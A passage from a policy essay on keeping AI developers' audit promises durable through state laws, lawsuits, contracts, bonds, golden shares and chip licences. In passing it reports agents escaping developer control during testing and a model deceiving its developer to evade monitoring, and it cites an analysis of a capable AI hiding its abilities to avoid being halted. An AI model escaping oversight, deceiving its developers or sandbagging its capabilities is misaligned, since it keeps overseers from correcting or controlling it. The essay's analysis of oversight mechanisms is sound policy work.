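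The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake. A reportable incident usually has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not during a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

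California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued under broader state laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in.

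California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the allegation is true, a large state with subpoena powers struggled to get the facts months after an incident that had made headlines. An attorney general acting without public support would probably learn less.

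If the public stopped paying attention, enforcement in both states would depend on an elected official who could win little credit for it. Developers would still have to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Those summaries are exempt from public records law, so campaigners could not check whether anyone had read them. Staff could report breaches, but SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed that group. Only the state's general whistleblower law protects other employees.

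New York's office should be less exposed to fading interest because developers pay its operating costs. It can also add reporting requirements without a new statute. From January, a large developer may operate a frontier model in the state only if it files a disclosure statement with the office and pays its share of those costs. This is formally a licensing requirement, but the penalty for a developer that never files is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

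### Federal attempts to override state laws

A state legislature can repeal either act. Some developers might oppose repeal, since OpenAI asked California for more regulation after its own security incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The federal government is a greater threat to both acts than state repeal.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the agencies have to persuade a court or wait for Congress. A Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws stalled in September 2026. Meanwhile, Illinois has joined California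 and New York in passing a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

All three laws therefore survive mainly because Congress has not agreed on a replacement. One federal statute could override them all, and it might pass more easily if voters stopped paying attention.

SB 53 can also lose force without a vote in Congress. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract required immediate delivery of a new model, for example, the developer might argue that the contract overrode an audit rule in its framework. Developers can also challenge disclosure laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general, Bonta, over a separate state law on training data, arguing that the law destroyed trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *xAI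 Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

### Liability for false promises

A developer that advertises outside audits but skips them may break laws against deceiving customers, which many officials can enforce. In August 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about its failure to confirm that its test environment was secure, and demanded that it stop such tests until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama then began investigating whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Florida's June lawsuit also alleges deception, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*.

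These officials come from both parties, so a change in one state or in one party's priorities would not stop them all. The Lanham Act, a federal law, also lets companies sue rivals whose false advertising takes business from them. If one developer pays for audits and another only pretends to, the first has a motive to sue that doesn't depend on public concern. But it may hold back if its own record would not survive the same scrutiny.

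The weakness of deception law is that a developer can comply by withdrawing its promise. If it openly announces that it has dropped outside audits, it deceives nobody. The risk of a lawsuit may even lead companies to write vaguer safety policies.

Investors have similar rights under the US Securities Act of 1933. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Law firms take these cases for a share of the money, so the suits don't depend on public outrage. If Anthropic's October filing had claimed that the company audited every dangerous model when it did not, buyers in the November sale could have sued.

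Investors generally have a year from discovering the problem to bring such a claim, and never more than three years from the offering. For later statements, they usually have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. They must also have lost money. If a developer skips an audit, beats its rival to market and sees its share price rise, its investors have no loss to recover. They will care about the missing audit only if it leads to an accident or scandal that lowers the price.

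A court order can make a company's promise much harder to withdraw. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises, and the company accepted a 20-year order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. If California won an order requiring outside audits, OpenAI would have to persuade a judge to change it, whereas it can rewrite a framework itself. An official would still have to notice and pursue any breach.

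### Contracts that outsiders can enforce

The Bangladesh Accord outlived the outrage that produced it because unions could take brands to arbitration. An AI developer could sign a similar contract with a union federation, a group of hospitals and banks that use its models, or a charity with money for lawyers. The contract would forbid the developer from releasing a model above an agreed threshold until an auditor had sent its report to both sides. If the developer released the model anyway, arbitrators could order it to withdraw the model and pay compensation.

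No developer appears to have signed such a contract over catastrophic risk, though companies have used outside experts to settle other questions about AI. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on that declaration, so the company had a commercial reason to want it verified independently.

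A safety contract needs a partner whose motive to enforce it would outlast public pressure. A bank that could be sued over a faulty model has such a motive, but it may care little about whether the model could help someone make weapons. A charity may care more about such risks but run out of money.

Even a partner that is motivated to enforce a contract might accept payment to waive it. Suppose that skipping an audit would benefit the developer by 40 units, harm its contract partner by 5 and harm everyone else by 100. Any payment between 5 and 40 would leave both parties better off, so they could agree to waive the audit while the public bore most of the harm. The developer would find this harder if it had signed separate contracts with several organisations, because each would have to agree. The contract could also require the parties to publish any waiver, but that would help little if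 nobody were paying attention.

A contract that hasn't expired is harder to undo than a framework, because the developer needs the other side's agreement. Outsiders could avoid the renewals that the Bangladesh Accord needed by asking for a contract that lasts until both sides agree to end it, or for as long as the developer sells models above the threshold.

### Money at risk in advance

A developer could deposit money with an independent custodian and automatically forfeit the deposit if it released an unaudited model. The custodian would not need to understand AI, because it would need to check only whether the model was on sale and whether an auditor had filed a certificate.

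In the invented example from the first section, keeping a safety promise cost the developer 10 units. If the developer is certain to lose its bond when it skips an audit, a bond of just over 10 is enough to deter it. If it can contest the loss and has only a one-in-four chance of losing the bond, the bond has to be more than 40. The bond must also grow with the market, because if waiting for an audit came to cost 60 units, even the certain loss of a 50-unit bond would no longer deter the developer.

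Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before opening a surface mine. If a company leaves without restoring the land, the regulator uses the bond to pay for the restoration. But some states let large companies rely on their own financial strength instead of setting money aside, and three of the biggest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. AI developers would probably ask for the same exception.

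If a private contract creates the bond, American courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum that far exceeds the likely harm. A statute could avoid that problem, but no AI law appears to require such a bond. Such a law might also be politically easy to repeal, because every developer with money tied up would want it back.

Compulsory insurance would add an enforcer with its own money at stake. An insurer might insist on an audit before covering a release, whether or not voters cared. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed combining such insurance with stricter liability, including punitive damages for taking risks that no insurer could cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, began offering audits and insurance for AI agents in 2025, but several large insurers asked American regulators that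 year to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary policies.

Insurers also care only about losses they would have to pay. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and an audit would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The audit would save society $1 billion on average but save the insurer only $10 million. If the audit causes a delay that costs the developer $50 million, the insurer has no financial reason to insist on the audit.

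Nuclear operators in the United States have a financial stake in each other's safety. Each must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own cover. A shared fund for AI developers would give rivals a reason to check one another's audits, but they might agree to keep the standards low.

### Ownership and vetoes

The vote gave new voters a say in later decisions, including ones they could no longer force on the elite. A special share in a developer could do something similar. The company's charter could require the board to get the shareholder's consent before releasing an unaudited model above the threshold or weakening that clause. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee gives genuine outsiders a direct veto, so this design remains an idea.

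Governments already use golden shares in other industries. The US government received one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of the company. It lets the president block certain plant closures and cuts in investment. When the government took about 10% of Intel that summer, it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The golden share carries no significant financial interest, but it gives the government more control over the decisions it covers than the Intel stake does.

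A veto lasts longer if its holder has a reason of its own to use it. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes at Volkswagen, which under a special law from 1960 is enough to block major decisions. The state wants to protect local jobs, and it kept the veto even after the European Commission challenged the law in court. No shareholder has an equally obvious interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. A government might use the veto to win military contracts, and a union might trade it for job guarantees.

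One alternative is a panel of citizens chosen by lot and paid from a fund that the developer could not withdraw. Its members would be replaced without elections or campaigns, so the panel could keep working through a long period of public indifference. But they would depend on expert staff to explain the audits, and a developer could try to influence those experts. The panel would also need access to the developer's records and a right to go straight to court, because its veto would be useless if it learned of a release only afterwards.

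Giving the public shares without a veto would do much less. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Receiving the dividend did not give residents control over its size. An AI dividend would not give the public control either, and people who depended on it might even want developers to release models quickly.

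### Licences for chips, computing and power

A government could refuse a developer new chips, computing services or electricity unless the developer had an audit certificate. Such a licence is the clearest example of a rule that favours caution by default. Officials could also measure electricity or computing more easily than danger, and could act before a model is released.

The United States already licenses exports of advanced chips, but American developers do not need a licence to use them at home. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator order large new data centres to cut their power use in an emergency, but only to keep the grid running. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building controls into the hardware. A chip could, for instance, need a renewable licence to run at full capacity.

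Cloud companies could enforce a licence on the government's behalf. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, proposed that cloud companies collect a tax on AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The cloud company would first check a developer's token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply an average rate, and if that failed too, it would inspect the system directly. The tax is meant to protect public revenue, but the same company could also refuse to run any model that lacked an audit certificate. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before income from AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens.

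Some developers own their data centres, and several large cloud companies have invested in developers. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that both builds models and runs them. But a company's checks on itself add little to a voluntary promise, so the audit rule would need an independent inspector.

Officials may also use a licence for purposes other than safety. A government that could withhold chips from an unaudited model could also withhold them from a developer that refused a military contract. Mohseni notes that binding institutions move the problem to whoever enforces them.

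Repealing a licensing law would require a new statute, but an agency friendly to industry could weaken the law sooner by approving every application. Independent courts and fixed criteria would make that harder. Mohseni also argues that any commitment device works best if people build it while they still have leverage, because they have to bargain over its terms.

### Rigid rules and mistakes

A durable rule can lock in a bad requirement, because AI changes quickly and a test that seems sensible this year may be useless in two years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a dilemma for policymakers, who risk locking in ineffective rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. The paper supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while the state collects evidence and checks their claims. That evidence should help future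 legislators write better laws, but they will also need a reason to act on it.

Rigid rules can be too lax as well as too strict. SB 53's definition of a serious incident turned out to be too narrow within a year, and a rule that nobody could change would have kept the gap open. A useful binding rule therefore has to be open to correction but hard to weaken for convenience.

One option is a notice period, in which a developer announces a change to its safety commitments some months before it takes effect. This is stronger than the current state laws, which require only an explanation within 30 days of the change. It gives staff and rivals time to object, but if none of them can stop the change, the notice period only delays it.

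Another design is one-way tightening, which lets a developer make its rules stricter but never looser. It is very durable, but it would keep a useless test in place and might discourage companies from making ambitious promises. People may also disagree about whether a change makes the rules stricter or looser. When Anthropic reduced its testing schedule in 2024, for example, it also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

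Requiring outsiders to approve any weakening of a rule avoids some of these problems, if the outsiders judge well enough. Suppose a developer proposes ten changes. Six correct mistakes and do 5 units of good each, while four remove useful safeguards and do 20 units of harm each. Making all ten changes produces a net loss of 50 units, and banning all changes produces no gain or loss. An outside reviewer who judges each change correctly 80% of the time produces an average net gain of 8 units. A reviewer who is right less than about 73% of the time does worse than the ban.

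The choice of threshold also matters, because an audit rule that applied only to models the developer found dangerous would discourage it from looking for danger, as Anthropic's old pause rule may have done. Mohseni derives a similar result for AI systems. When people halt any AI they know to be highly capable, and such AIs are not too common, a capable AI will hide its ability if what it gives up by hiding is less than (1 − η)*V*. Here *V* is what the AI expects to gain by continuing, and η (eta) is the chance that a test exposes the deception.

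To avoid giving developers the same incentive, the rule could require an audit of every model above a certain training size, whatever the developer's own tests found. That threshold will go out of date, but an outside reviewer could update it without removing the duty to audit. The audit and the need for outside consent are the most important parts to lock in. The tests can then change as researchers learn more.

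### Comparing the designs

The ranking below, from most to least durable, is a judgement about how well each design would preserve the audit promise if public attention disappeared. It assumes each design is competently drafted. "Cost" means the burden on the developer.

| Design | Durability | Cost | Feasibility now | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charter clause with an outside veto | High, since weakening it needs the holder's consent | High | Legally possible, but no developer has given outsiders an audit veto | Insiders may choose or influence the holder |
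| 2. Licence for chips, computing or power | High while officials want to enforce it | High | Low, because it needs new law, though some controls already exist | Officials may have other aims |
| 3. Contract with arbitration | Fairly high until it expires | Medium | Possible now if a developer agrees | The other party can sell its consent |
| 4. Bond or compulsory insurance | Medium | Medium, rising with the sum at risk | Bonds are possible now, but full insurance against catastrophe is not | The sum may be too small to deter a breach |
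| 5. Law enforcing a developer's own framework | Low, unless weakening needs outside consent | Low | Already in force in California and due in New York in January 2027 | The developer can rewrite the framework |
| 6. Liability for false statements | Low for the promise, though the law itself may last | Low | Already in force | The developer can stop making the promise |
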